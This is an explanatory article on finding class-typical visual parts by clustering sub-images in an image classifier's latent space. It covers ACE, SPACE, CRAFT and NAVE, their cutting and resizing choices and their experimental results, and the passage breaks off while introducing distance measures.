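# Finding the typical visual parts of a class by clustering sub-images in a network's latent space

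## What the method does and where it came from

Clustering sub-images is a way of studying an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. An analyst cuts many pictures of one class into pieces, runs each piece through the classifier on its own, and groups the pieces that produce similar activity inside it. A group usually shows one recurring thing, such as a wheel, a kind of fur or a stretch of road, and the analyst doesn't have to define the groups beforehand. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues published the best-known version, Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019).

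### Layers, activations and latent representations

The classifiers are neural networks, which are chains of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers from the layer before it, forms weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results on. Each resulting number is called an activation. Training adjusts the weights over many labelled examples until the network tends to output the right labels.

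*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a network that is small and old by present standards but clearly shows how convolutional networks are built. A variant of it won the 2012 round of a contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network accepts pictures of exactly 224 by 224 pixels. The first five layers are convolutional, which means they apply the same small filters at every position in the picture. The next three are fully connected, which means every unit takes input from every unit of the layer before. The network then produces 1,000 numbers, one per class, and a final function turns them into probabilities.

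If the computation stops one layer before the class scores, the result is a list of 4,096 activations, one for each unit in that layer. This list is the picture's latent representation at that layer, and it can also be read as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of the field, uses "latent space" for the space that a layer's outputs span, so every layer has its own latent space.

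Distances in this space matter because the later layers have nothing else to work with. *FACE* (2025), a paper on a newer method of the same family, writes the network as f(x) = h(g(x)), where g turns the picture x into its latent representation and h turns the representation into class scores. If two pictures have the same g, they must get the same scores. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, make the same point about networks that pass information only forwards: once a layer maps two inputs to one representation, no later layer can recover the difference. (This assumes that no connection bypasses the layer.)

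Real pairs of pictures have representations that are close rather than identical, so the guarantee is weaker. Their scores can differ by at most L times the distance between the two representations, where L is the steepest rate at which the later layers can change their output. L may be large, so a short distance is good evidence, but not proof, that the network treats two inputs alike. In practice, neighbours do tend to share visible properties. For example, Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, mention early work in which red cars lay near one another in latent space.

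Images that are close together in a network's latent space do not necessarily look alike to people. Feather and colleagues recorded the activations that a natural picture produced at a given layer, then adjusted an image of white noise until it produced nearly the same activations. They did this for ten visual networks and asked people to sort the resulting images into 16 categories. People recognized fewer images as the matched layer got deeper, falling to near chance at the latest layers, while the networks still classified the altered noise like the original picture. Such noise will not appear in the clusters, because sub-images come from photographs, but the network may still group sub-images by a shared feature that no viewer would pick out.

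### One class from start to finish

Suppose an analyst wants to know what in certain photographs leads a network to label them "police van". The analyst gathers pictures of police vans, called the discovery images, and cuts each into sub-images. Some show a small patch of asphalt or a letter, others a wheel or most of a door. The network takes only one input size, so the analyst rescales each sub-image to fit and feeds it in as though it were a whole photograph. Meynen, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas, in *Interpreting Deep Models by Explaining Their Predictions*, object that the network then receives patterns at sizes and proportions far from those it was trained on.

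For each sub-image, the analyst records the latent representation at one chosen layer. A clustering algorithm then groups the representations that lie close together. Tyres from many vans form one cluster, asphalt another, and the "Police" lettering a third. Grass beside a single van may also form a tight cluster, but the analyst discards it because it comes from only one picture and so isn't typical of the class.

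The remaining clusters are recurring patterns, but the clustering doesn't show which of them affect the label. To find out, the analyst tests how each pattern affects the police-van score, for instance by removing it from pictures. Ghorbani and colleagues report that the lettering, but not the asphalt, was important for this class.

The analyst can then use the clusters to explain a single new photograph. They cut it up in the same way and assign each piece to the nearest cluster. This shows what the picture contains, for example road, tyres and police lettering, and which of these usually raise the score. ACE as published explains whole classes. Ghorbani and colleagues did assign pieces of new pictures to clusters, but they did so to check the importance scores.

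### What it adds to heatmaps and named concepts

The most common way to explain a classifier's decision is a heatmap, which colours the pixels of one picture according to how much each contributed to the score. If the side of a van lights up, the cause might be the lettering, the white paint, the sliding door or the window, and the heatmap does not distinguish between them. Schwalbe objects that heatmaps are local, meaning that they describe the network's behaviour around one input but not how it encodes things internally. Someone who reads fifty heatmaps still has to work out an account of the class for themselves, which is risky. Ghorbani and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and others in which people confidently found support for contradictory conclusions in identical heatmaps.

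Clustering groups the bright region, a piece of this van's side, with pieces of other vans that the network represents in nearly the same way. If all of them carry lettering, on paint of several colours and on doors as well as bonnets, then what they share is much less likely to be the paint or the door.

A different family of methods starts from concepts that people have already named. Schwalbe traces these methods from Network Dissection (2017), which matched single filters of a network to predefined visual concepts, to Net2Vec and TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), both from 2018, which matched such concepts to directions in latent space. With TCAV, the analyst supplies example pictures of a concept such as stripes and learns whether moving a zebra's representation towards "stripes" raises the zebra score. The answer is clear, but each concept needs its own set of hand-picked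 examples, and a concept that nobody thought of never gets tested, with no sign that anything is missing.

In ACE's results for the basketball class, the most important cluster was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Someone listing concepts to test would probably begin with the ball, the hoop and the court.

The drawback is that the clusters have no names. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, a survey-like paper from 2026, describes the usual remedy, in which users look at representative images or highlighted regions and name the concept themselves.

 

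People still use their judgement, but only later, once there are clusters to look at. The two approaches also combine well. ACE scores its clusters with TCAV, using each cluster's sub-images in place of the hand-picked examples.

### Frequent, distinctive, used

Three properties of a visual pattern are easy to run together:

- A pattern is frequent in a class if a large share of the class's pictures contain it.
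- It is distinctive of the class if, among all the pictures that contain it, a large share belong to the class.
- The network uses it if the class score changes when the pattern appears or disappears.

Frequency and distinctiveness are properties of a collection of pictures, whereas use concerns the network. A cluster is class-typical if its sub-images come from many different discovery images, so the term covers only frequency.

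In *What Makes Paris Look like Paris?* (2015, a reprint of a 2012 paper), Doersch, Singh and colleagues use street photographs to illustrate the difference between frequent and distinctive visual elements. Sidewalks and cars are common in Paris but hardly distinguish it from other places. The Eiffel Tower is extremely distinctive, but it made up less than 0.0001% of their data.

How much a network relies on a part can differ from both how common the part is and how distinctive it is. Asphalt appears in almost every picture of a police van, yet Ghorbani and colleagues found it unimportant. Tyres are no more distinctive of police vans than asphalt is, since every lorry and bus has them, but they were among the most important clusters for the class. They can still help the network because most of the 1,000 ImageNet classes are not vehicles, and a tyre is evidence against all of those. A network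 may also ignore a distinctive part. If it can get the label right from the lettering, it may never come to depend on the roof lights.

Counting how often an object appears in the training pictures can't replace the test, though it can be tempting to stop there. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 basketball training pictures they looked through, which offers a natural explanation of why the network relies on jerseys. But a similar count could be made for asphalt.

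### From patch discovery to ACE

Computer vision researchers were clustering patches of photographs well before anyone used the clusters to explain a network. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Mid-Level Discriminative Patches*, Singh, Gupta and Efros (2012) wanted building blocks for recognition that were larger than edges and corners but not necessarily whole objects. A good patch had to occur often and be distinguishable from the rest of the visual world. They described each patch by its histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), a hand-designed tally of the edge directions in each cell of a grid.

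Ordinary k-means clustering, which assigns every item to the nearest of k centres and moves the centres until they settle, did badly on these descriptions, often grouping patches that looked nothing alike. Singh and colleagues blamed the distance measure. A trained detector would provide a better one, but training a detector already requires a good cluster.

Singh and colleagues got around this problem by alternating between clustering patches and training detectors. They started with tens of thousands of tiny k-means clusters and trained a detector for each one to separate its members from patches of 6,000 random Flickr photographs. They then ran the detector on the half of the discovery images not used to train it, made the five patches with the strongest responses the cluster's new members, swapped the halves and repeated. After four or five rounds, the clusters stopped changing. Some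 of the best showed horses' legs and muzzles, while others showed plates or the corners of trains. They scored each detector's distinctiveness by dividing the number of times it fired on the discovery images by the number of times it fired on the discovery images and random photographs combined.

Doersch and colleagues used a similar method to describe the look of cities, comparing Google Street View pictures of one city with those of eleven others. For Paris, it found balconies, railings, street signs and lampposts. It found few elements for American cities, and some of those were car brands and road tunnels, which may well distinguish the photographs but reveal little about architecture. They also criticized k-means because it divides up the entire space, so the rare distinctive patches get lost in clusters full of uninformative ones.

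The next step was to replace HOG with a network's activations. In *Mid-level Deep Pattern Mining*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2014) cut out square patches, resized them to the network's input and recorded the 4,096 activations of its first fully connected layer. The later method uses the same three steps but groups the patches differently. Li, Liu and colleagues kept only the positions of each patch's 20 largest activations and added a tag for whether the patch came from the target category. They then searched for recurring sets of positions with association rule mining, a technique first developed to find which goods shoppers buy together.

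Two quantities govern the search. The support of a pattern P is the share of all patches that contain it. Its confidence is the share of those patches that come from the target category. Multiplied together they give

supp(P and target) = supp(P) × conf(P → target),

the share of all patches that both contain the pattern and belong to the category. A minimum on support and confidence therefore secures frequency, and a high minimum on confidence secures distinctiveness as well.

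In a preliminary test on 67 kinds of indoor scene, accuracy fell from 65.15% with all the activations to 56.33% with only the 20 largest, then rose to 59.15% when their values were discarded and only their positions kept. The finished system reached 69.69%, better than earlier patch-discovery methods. The network, already trained on ImageNet, only supplied the activations, and a separate linear classifier chose the scene label. A pattern common in laundries was therefore informative about laundries but did not explain why any network classified an image as a laundry.

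In *Explaining Distributed Neural Activations via Unsupervised Learning*, Kolouri, Martin and Hoffmann set out to explain a trained network. They located the regions of a picture to which the network responded most, clustered the activations for those regions, and obtained groups showing car wheels, roads, hats and vehicle emblems. Schwalbe credits ACE with the first unsupervised treatment of patterns spread over many units, but Kolouri, Martin and Hoffmann's paper appears to be older than ACE, since its newest references date from 2016.

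Their check on importance was weak, however. They trained a classifier only on the clusters present in each picture, and on six classes it reached 81.9%, against 85.18% for the network. This shows that the clusters carry plenty of information about the class, but it doesn't test whether the network's own decision depends on that information.

In developing ACE, Ghorbani and colleagues thought a precise definition of "concept" too hard to give, so they listed three requirements instead. *Meaningfulness* requires an example to mean something on its own, and roughly the same thing to different people. A segment of striped fur can meet this requirement, but a single pixel cannot. *Coherency* requires the examples of a concept to look alike and to differ from the examples of other concepts. *Importance* requires the concept's presence to be necessary for the network to predict the class correctly.

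ACE cuts pictures into segments, which are irregular pieces of adjacent and similarly coloured pixels, to get meaningful examples. It then clusters the segments and removes outliers to make the groups coherent, and uses the TCAV score to measure importance. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that a person could do the cutting and grouping by hand. ACE replaces that person with a segmentation algorithm and distances in the network's latent space. They concede that the method then depends on how reliably those distances measure visual similarity.

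The importance requirement is that a concept be necessary, but TCAV, the measure used for it, tests only whether moving towards the concept raises the score. A pattern can raise the score without being necessary.

The list omits distinctiveness, which the patch-discovery work had built into the search. ACE forms its clusters from pictures of one class without comparing them with other classes, so asphalt passes as a good cluster and only the importance test gives it a low score. This also helps explain why ACE could go back to plain k-means. The network's activations were a better space for measuring distance than HOG, and ACE was designed to find what is common within a class, whereas Doersch and colleagues were looking for rare patches among many uninteresting ones.

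Later methods follow the same outline but change the techniques used in it. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) defines unsupervised concept discovery broadly, as building concept representations without annotations that specify their meaning. According to *FACE*, methods usually collect latent representations from one class, apply clustering or non-negative matrix factorisation (which describes each representation as a sum of several parts), and then compute an importance score. *FACE* itself uses factorisation, but clustering is still in use. For example, *CLEAR-HPV* (2026) applies k-means to the latent representations of microscope slide tiles to find tissue patterns associated with human papillomavirus.

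## Cutting out sub-images and fitting them to the network's input

### Which pictures to cut

An analyst studying a network's police-van class first has to decide which photographs belong to it. They can use the photographs that people labelled "police van" or those that the network assigns to the class. The two sets will mostly overlap, but only the first includes police vans that the network misclassifies as ambulances, and only the second includes ambulances that it misclassifies as police vans.

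Ghorbani and colleagues chose pictures by label, drawing 50 at random from the training set for each of 100 ImageNet classes. In *CRAFT*, a relative of ACE that uses factorization in place of clustering, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) chose pictures by the network's predictions, because they wanted to understand the network rather than how people had labelled the data. They warn that an analyst who keeps only correctly classified pictures may miss important biases and failures.

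In one example, a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. CRAFT traced the error to two patterns from the shovel class, dirt and ski pants, which people often wear when they clear snow from a driveway. Such mistakes show what the network will classify as a shovel, but a set of pictures labelled "shovel" contains none of them.

Choosing pictures by the network's predictions also leaves some out, because police vans that the network fails to recognize never enter the set. An analyst who wants to know why the network misses them needs the pictures labelled as police vans. Some analyses use only pictures that have the class as both their label and their prediction. *FACE* describes a test that starts from correctly classified pictures, so that any change in the prediction must come from the method's own approximation. That is sensible for such a test, but a discovery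 set chosen in the same way would exclude both the police vans that the network misses and the other pictures that it mistakes for police vans.

The choice between labels and predictions matters more when the network is wrong more often. If it is right 99.9% of the time, the two sets of pictures are nearly the same. They are also likely to be more alike for training pictures than for new ones, because the network was fitted to the training labels. An analyst interested in errors should therefore cut up new pictures. Using predictions also means that nobody needs to label those pictures first.

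The number of pictures also matters, because ACE cannot find a pattern that is missing from the pictures it receives, as Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2023) point out in *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts*. Ghorbani and colleagues found 50 pictures sufficient and suggest this may be because the patterns occur so often in each class. But if a pattern appears in only one of every hundred pictures of a class, a random draw of 50 will miss it about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). Even when the draw includes one such picture, ACE will probably discard the resulting cluster because it comes from too few pictures.

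### Segments, crops and tiles

ACE cuts pictures with SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering), an algorithm that groups pixels by colour and position and lets the user choose roughly how many segments it makes. Ghorbani and colleagues ran it three times on each picture, for 15, 50 and 80 segments. This gives about 145 sub-images per picture, or about 7,250 for the 50 discovery images of a class. Each pixel appears in three sub-images, one at each resolution.

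The three resolutions are meant to yield objects, parts of objects, and textures, but even the largest segments are fairly small. The average segment covers 6.7% of the picture when there are 15 segments, 2% when there are 50, and 1.25% when there are 80. A van that fills a third of the picture would take up about five of the largest segments, so those segments would show parts such as doors and windscreens. A whole object can fit in one segment only if it is small in the picture, as a face often is.

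Ghorbani and colleagues considered using neural networks trained to divide pictures into meaningful objects, but these are slower and most work at only one level of detail. SLIC is fast and works at any level, but some of its segments are meaningless by themselves, and others combine several objects or textures.

SLIC uses only colour and position, so it cuts up a picture in the same way for every network. Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations*, object that its segments may have little to do with what a particular network picks out. They compared SLIC and a similar algorithm with segments made by clustering a network's own activations. In a photograph of a ship, SLIC divided the open water into something like a grid. In a photograph of a car with a person beside it, both colour-based algorithms isolated parts of the person, whereas the activation-based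 segments grouped the person with the wheels. The network had been trained on STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, none of them human, so its training did little to encourage a separate representation of people. With ten clusters instead of five, however, the person did get a separate segment.

Segments also work poorly when the important feature is itself an edge, such as a dark crack in grey concrete. SLIC tends to draw borders where colour changes, which here is along the crack. The crack may then become a thin strip with no concrete on either side, or it may lie on the border between two segments and not be properly visible in either.

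CRAFT avoids this problem by taking rectangular crops at random. A crop keeps the real surroundings of whatever it shows, and its border doesn't depend on the edges in the picture. But a crop rarely isolates one thing. A crop around a wheel will include some road and some bodywork, and a clustering method that puts each sub-image in exactly one group can't file the crop under all three. CRAFT can handle mixed crops because factorization describes each one as a sum of several patterns.

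A regular grid is simpler still. Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues divide each picture into square patches that don't overlap and feed them to the network one at a time. They then cluster the network's filters by which patches activate them most, rather than clustering the patches themselves. The grid covers the whole picture evenly and involves no randomness, but it can cut through objects, so a wheel may be whole in one picture and split across four patches in another.

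Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023), in *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, add a selection step to the grid. They first compute a heatmap of each picture with a method called Grad-CAM. They then rank the tiles by importance and keep the top 10%. A tile's importance is

ψ = (sum of the heatmap values in the tile) / (number of pixels in the tile with a value above zero).

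Dividing by the number of positive pixels rather than by all the pixels favours small, strong features. A tile with 20 pixels at 0.9 and the rest at 0 scores 0.9, while a tile with 2,000 pixels at 0.5 scores 0.5. A pinhole can therefore outrank a large area of less important metal.

The selection removes most of the background before clustering begins, so there are fewer irrelevant clusters, but the clusters no longer cover everything that the class's images contain. ACE could show that asphalt is common in pictures of police vans but unimportant, whereas SPACE would probably discard the asphalt at the start. If the heatmap misses a feature that the network uses, no later step can recover it.

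The size of the pieces matters however the analyst cuts them. A piece much smaller than a wheel can show only rubber or metal, and a much larger one shows the wheel together with half the van. Posada-Moreno and colleagues ran ACE on networks trained to spot cracks in concrete and measured the share of its clusters that showed cracks. The share fell from 79% with 15 segments per picture to 23% with 200 for VGG-16 networks, from 59% to 14% for ResNet-18, and from 24% to 14% for DenseNet-121.

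The same experiments support ACE's use of several resolutions at once. Posada-Moreno and colleagues tested three network designs on each of three sets of pictures. In eight of the nine combinations, merging the segments from the 15, 50 and 80 runs gave a larger share of relevant clusters than any single resolution did. For DenseNet-121 on cracks, for example, the merged runs reached 45%, compared with 33% for the best single resolution.

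### Stretching and padding

Most of these pieces are far smaller than the network's input, and many have the wrong shape. Ghorbani and colleagues say in their main text that they resize each segment to the input size without preserving its proportions, and in their appendix that they pad it with grey of value 117.5. The two descriptions agree if the grey only fills out the irregular segment to a rectangle, which is then stretched. Posada-Moreno and colleagues, who used ACE as their baseline, describe the step this way.

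Which of these happens makes a considerable difference. For example, suppose a segment fits into a rectangle 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the network's input is 300 by 300.

- If the analyst stretches the rectangle to fit, its width grows threefold and its height sixfold. A round headlamp becomes an oval twice as tall as it is wide.
- If the analyst pads the rectangle to a square and then enlarges the square, the headlamp stays round but becomes three times as large, and at least half of the input is grey.
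- If the analyst only pads, the headlamp keeps its size and its shape, but the rectangle takes up less than 6% of the input and grey fills the rest.

Enlarging a segment also blurs it. As Posada-Moreno and colleagues describe it, ACE uses bicubic interpolation, which calculates each new pixel from a small neighbourhood of the original ones. This produces smooth transitions but can't add detail that the original lacked. A segment 20 pixels across has no fine texture left after being enlarged fifteenfold, and the network may represent two such segments similarly only because both are blurred.

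Ghorbani and colleagues chose the value 117.5 because it corresponds to zero in the input of Inception-V3, the network they studied. A filter that receives only zeros has nothing to respond to, so the grey area should have little effect. But it outlines the segment with a sharp edge that was not in the photograph. Fel and colleagues argue that filling in a fixed value can bias the results in this way, and they illustrate this with ACE clusters for churches, garbage trucks and English springers.

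Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Multi-Depth Concept Extraction for Post-Hoc Vision Encoder Explanation*, make a more general version of the objection. A network learns from whole photographs, so a segment on a blank background is probably unlike anything in its training data. As evidence, they tested CONE-SHAP, another method that uses SLIC segments, by training a separate classifier to predict a picture's class from its map of clusters alone. On two sets of pictures with ten classes each, this classifier scored 10.0% and 10.4%, about what guessing would achieve. On photographs of 200 bird species it scored 1.1%, while the network itself scored 56.8%. The same test on CRAFT, which uses crops, gave 57.2% for the birds.

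This result suggests that masked segments are a problem, but Boubekki and colleagues say only that unfamiliar inputs "could" explain the failure. They did not run CONE-SHAP with crops in place of segments, and it differs from CRAFT in other ways too. A score no better than guessing might also come from some other fault in how the method assigns pieces to clusters.

### When size carries meaning

Enlarging a sub-image discards its original size, which is sometimes what the analyst wants. Ghorbani and colleagues report a cluster containing two car windows, one twice as big as the other. Photographers stand at different distances from cars, so you can tell little about a car from the size of its window in a picture, and a network that recognizes cars has to do so at different sizes.

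In a factory the camera is usually fixed, so a feature's size in the picture reflects its real size. Suppose a network inspects metal castings in pictures of 210 by 210 pixels. A drilled hole 42 pixels across belongs in the part, but a hole 6 pixels across is a pinhole, a defect that formed as the metal set. The analyst cuts out a square of 30 by 30 pixels around a pinhole and enlarges it sevenfold to fill the input. The pinhole is now 42 pixels across and, apart from its softer edges, looks like a drilled hole, so the network may represent it as part of a sound casting. The analyst could then conclude that the network does not use pinholes when in fact it relies on them.

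SPACE keeps the size constant by tiling the input with the 30-pixel square, seven across and seven down, which gives 49 pinholes, each 6 pixels wide. Posada-Moreno and colleagues justify this by noting that each activation in a convolutional layer depends only on a limited region of the input, its receptive field. If a tile is larger than the receptive field needed to detect a feature, the network should detect that feature in the tile much as it would in the original picture.

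This reasoning is sounder for early layers than for late ones, whose larger receptive fields can cover several copies of the tile. Posada-Moreno and colleagues took their latent representations from a fully connected layer just before the class scores, where every unit can draw on the entire input. At that depth, a picture of 49 pinholes may be about as unusual an input as one enormous pinhole, though at least each hole is the right size.

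### How SPACE compared with ACE

Posada-Moreno and colleagues tested both methods on three public sets of pictures. The first contains 20,000 photographs of cracked concrete and 20,000 of uncracked concrete. The second shows metal nuts, some bent, scratched, flipped or stained with colour, and the third shows leather with various kinds of damage. From the second and third sets, they studied the class with coloured marks, which had only 22 pictures of nuts and 19 of leather.

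They trained 30 networks on each set, ten for each of three designs, from different random seeds. Nearly all the networks classified at least 99% of the test pictures correctly. They then ran ACE with several numbers of segments and SPACE with several tile sizes, and looked through the clusters. A cluster counted as "aligned" if it showed the feature that defines the class, such as a crack or a coloured mark. The table gives the average share of aligned clusters. The ACE column is for the merged 15, 50 and 80 segments, and the SPACE column gives the range over the tile sizes.

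| Pictures | Network | ACE | SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete cracks | DenseNet-121 | 0.45 | 0.94–1.00 |
| Concrete cracks | ResNet-18 | 0.63 | 0.86–0.89 |
| Concrete cracks | VGG-16 | 0.83 | 0.87–0.95 |
| Coloured marks on nuts | DenseNet-121 | 0.36 | 0.43–1.00 |
| Coloured marks on nuts | ResNet-18 | 0.23 | 0.70–1.00 |
| Coloured marks on nuts | VGG-16 | 0.37 | 0.57–1.00 |
| Coloured marks on leather | DenseNet-121 | 0.09 | 0.53–1.00 |
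| Coloured marks on leather | ResNet-18 | 0.11 | 0.13–0.45 |
| Coloured marks on leather | VGG-16 | 0.11 | 0.38–0.58 |

SPACE had a higher share of relevant clusters than ACE in every row, even at its worst tile size, mostly because it found fewer irrelevant ones. On the metal nuts, ACE produced about ten clusters per network, of which 2.4 to 3.8 showed coloured marks. SPACE usually produced one or two, and about one showed the marks. On leather, both methods found roughly one relevant cluster at best, but ACE also found eight or more irrelevant ones.

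Much of SPACE's advantage could therefore come from the heatmap, which removes 90% of the tiles before clustering. With 22 pictures of nuts and 25 tiles in each, only about 55 tiles remain, too few to form many clusters of any kind.

The difference in importance scores is more striking. For this comparison, Posada-Moreno and colleagues looked closely at a single VGG-16 network trained on concrete, with a test accuracy of 99.9%. They ran SPACE on it twice, with different tile sizes. Each run gave one cluster, which showed cracks and had an importance of 1.0, the highest possible. In three ACE runs, no cluster scored above 0.61, and nearly half scored 0.0. (The score is the share of "cracked" pictures whose class score rises when their representations move towards the cluster.)

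ACE did find clusters of cracks in these runs, but most of them scored close to zero, probably because cutting, padding and enlarging had changed the cracks so much that the network no longer represented them as cracks. Otherwise, the scores would mean that moving a picture's representation towards "crack" almost never makes the network more confident that the concrete is cracked, which is hard to believe of a network that detects cracks almost perfectly. These scores are the best evidence in the paper that the fitting step can spoil an explanation.

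Still, the figures of 1.0 and 0.61 come from example runs on one network, not from all thirty. The ACE runs also used different segmentation settings from the larger comparison. Only about 20% of their clusters contained cracks, while in the larger comparison the share for VGG-16 was 60% or more at every setting except 200 segments. The pattern also did not hold on the metal nuts, where two of the three ACE example runs gave high scores to clusters with red marks and the third found no such cluster.

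SPACE differs from ACE in several ways, any of which could have raised its scores. It chooses tiles by heatmap and repeats them instead of enlarging them. It groups them with OPTICS, an algorithm that looks for dense regions, where ACE uses k-means. It also tests each cluster against different pictures. ACE compares its enlarged segments with whole photographs, so its test may partly measure the difference between a segment and a photograph. SPACE compares its tiled pictures with others made from tiles cut at random from the remaining classes. Measuring how much the tiling contributed would require running SPACE with enlarged tiles and everything else the same.

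The measure of alignment also has weaknesses. Posada-Moreno and colleagues judged alignment by eye. They argue that this is safe because anyone can recognize a crack, and for the nuts they also had masks marking the defects. A greater weakness is that alignment measures agreement with people's reasons for the label, not with what the network relies on. If a network relies on something nobody intended, a cluster that reveals this would count as a failure.

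This happened with a fourth set of pictures, from a company that inspects metal castings. The set had 139 pictures of sound parts and 141 of defective ones, mostly with pinholes, and the network classified every test picture correctly. SPACE produced clusters of pinholes with high scores, but also important clusters showing a yellow line along an edge and letters on the back of the part. An expert explained that the defective parts had come from a different mould, with a slightly different shape and different letters. The network had learned to tell the moulds apart, which would be useless for finding defects in parts from a single mould.

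ACE also found the yellow lines, in large segments, but none of its clusters specifically showed pinholes. Someone relying on ACE alone would have concluded that the network ignored the defects and looked only at the mould. The pinholes may have been too small for ACE to isolate. The larger segments included too much else, and the smaller ones had to be enlarged a great deal.

Tiling also distorts the image. Opposite edges of a tile rarely match, so the joins produce lines that were not in the photograph. Dividing a picture into a six-by-six grid and filling it with one of the tiles creates five such lines in each direction. Posada-Moreno and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that networks for quality control seldom depend on such lines. They advise against using SPACE where the pictures contain features that resemble them.

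Concrete is a slightly awkward test case by that standard, because a straight join between lighter and darker concrete could be mistaken for a hairline crack. But the comparison pictures have the same joins, so joins alone should not give a cluster a high score.

### Networks trained on crops

Fel and colleagues cut out a crop, enlarge it to the full input size and rely on the network to handle the enlargement. They argue that networks are now commonly trained on altered copies of pictures, including crops, so a resized crop resembles what they were trained on. A crop also needs no grey filling and creates no joins.

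The argument is reasonable for networks trained in this way. A network that has learned to give the same label to a wheel at many sizes probably represents large and small wheels alike. If so, enlarging the wheel has little effect on how the network represents it.

But a network learns to handle only the sizes that occur in its training. If the training crops always covered at least a tenth of the photograph, the network was never trained on a piece that covered only a hundredth. The argument is weakest for factory inspection, where size separates a defect from a normal feature and engineers have reason not to train the network to ignore it. Fel and colleagues did not measure how much resizing changes a network's representations, so whether a particular network tolerates it still needs checking.

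### Clustering positions instead of sub-images

An analyst can also run the whole photograph through the network once, without cutting out sub-images. A convolutional layer applies its filters at every position, so its output is a grid, called a feature map, that keeps the layout of the photograph. Each position in the grid has a list of activations for the corresponding area of the photograph, and the analyst can cluster these lists. A 14 by 14 grid gives 196 lists from one run, whereas ACE needs 145 runs to process the segments of one photograph.

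Boubekki and colleagues use this approach in NAVE (Neuro-Activated Vision Explanations). They take feature maps from several depths, since early layers keep fine outlines and later layers carry more abstract information. The later maps are coarser, so NAVE enlarges them to match the finest one. It then rescales the activations so that layers with many filters don't dominate, joins each position's activations from all the chosen layers into one list, and clusters these lists with k-means. Enlarging the maps interpolates activations rather than the picture, so the network only ever receives an ordinary photograph.

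The result is a map in which each colour marks one cluster. Boubekki and colleagues fit the clusters on many pictures of a class together so that they are comparable across pictures. NAVE also works with vision transformers, a newer kind of network that splits a picture into small patches and processes each one using information from all the others.

NAVE's clusters retain much of the network's information about a picture. In the test on 200 bird species where CONE-SHAP scored 1.1%, a classifier given only the proportion of each picture belonging to each NAVE cluster scored 66.0% using the last two stages of the network. The network itself scored 56.8%, although the comparison also reflects the strength of the added classifier. Including an earlier stage lowered the classifier's score to 54.6%.

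Boubekki and colleagues also measured how well the clusters match objects. They took the largest box that fits inside each cluster region and counted how often the best of these boxes overlapped enough with the true box around an object. NAVE succeeded on 63.5% of a standard set of photographs, compared with 47.3% for CONE-SHAP and 43.1% for SLIC alone. Boubekki and colleagues acknowledge that these figures overstate how well the methods perform, because the test always picks the best region.

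The same measure helps show whether the regions reflect what the network has learned. For a small vision transformer with random weights, NAVE scored 45.2%, hardly better than SLIC. After training on ImageNet, the same design scored 68.7%. Training the network wouldn't change SLIC's segments. However, a larger transformer trained on ImageNet scored only 44.1%, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a network has learned little.

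The main drawback of clustering positions is that the activations at one position also depend on its surroundings. Its receptive field can cover much of the picture in deep layers, and all of it in a vision transformer. When Boubekki and colleagues applied NAVE to a portrait of a woman surrounded by flowers, the flowers above and the flowers below fell into different clusters. They conclude that the clusters depend on context as well as on the objects themselves.

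They saw a stronger effect in chest X-rays. They trained a network to detect pneumonia after adding a small black box at a random place in every healthy training image, so the network could learn to detect the box. When they applied NAVE to X-rays with a box, the box's cluster spread over an area far larger than the box. In networks trained without boxes, adding one to an X-ray only sometimes changed the map. The large receptive field makes the spread possible, but how far the cluster spreads seems to depend on what the network has learned.

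Suppose an analyst looking for the typical parts of a class finds a cluster of positions on the wheels of police vans. The network may have grouped them because they show wheels, or because they show wheels close to police lettering, and the map looks the same in both cases. If the analyst cuts out the wheel and feeds it in alone, the lettering can't affect the result. The analyst could also cover only the lettering in the whole photograph, but the cover has edges too, and the network may respond to those.

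## Measuring how alike two sub-images are to the network

After recording a layer's activations for each sub-image, the analyst must turn the activations into vectors and choose how to measure the distance between two vectors. Two sub-images can end up close together or far apart depending on these choices.

### From a grid of activations to a vector

A fully connected layer's activations already form a vector, so the analyst can use them as they are. A convolutional layer outputs a grid of vectors, one for each position. If the grid is 8 by 8 and the layer has 1,280 filters, the analyst can flatten the grid by joining the 64 vectors into one vector of 81,920 numbers. Or they can average each filter's activations over the 64 positions, which gives a vector of 1,280 numbers.

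Flattening preserves position, so sub-images that show the same part in different places can end up far apart. For example, if one filter responds to wheels and the grid has only two positions, a sub-image with a wheel on the left gives (1, 0), one with a wheel on the right gives (0, 1), and one with no wheel gives (0, 0). The two wheel vectors are about 1.41 apart, but each is only 1 away from the vector with no wheel. Averaging over the positions gives 0.5 for both sub-images with wheels and 0 for the one without, so the two wheels match.

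Averaging over positions discards the arrangement of the parts. It also can't distinguish a strong response in one place from a weak one everywhere, since (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) have the same average. Losing the arrangement is often acceptable for small sub-images, because a wheel's position within a crop mostly depends on where the analyst cut. Fel and colleagues average over positions in CRAFT, but Ghorbani and colleagues don't specify whether they do so in ACE.

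Averaging can also shorten the vectors of padded segments. If a segment fills a quarter of the input and the grey around it activates nothing, its vector is about a quarter as long as it would be if the same pattern filled the whole input, but points in the same direction. Only some distance measures ignore this difference in length.

### Three measures that can disagree

For two vectors a and b, the common measures are:

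- Euclidean distance, the length of the straight line between them: √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²
- Manhattan distance, the sum of the differences in each coordinate: Σ|aᵢ − bᵢ|
- Cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between them: Σaᵢbᵢ / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), where ‖a‖ is the length of a

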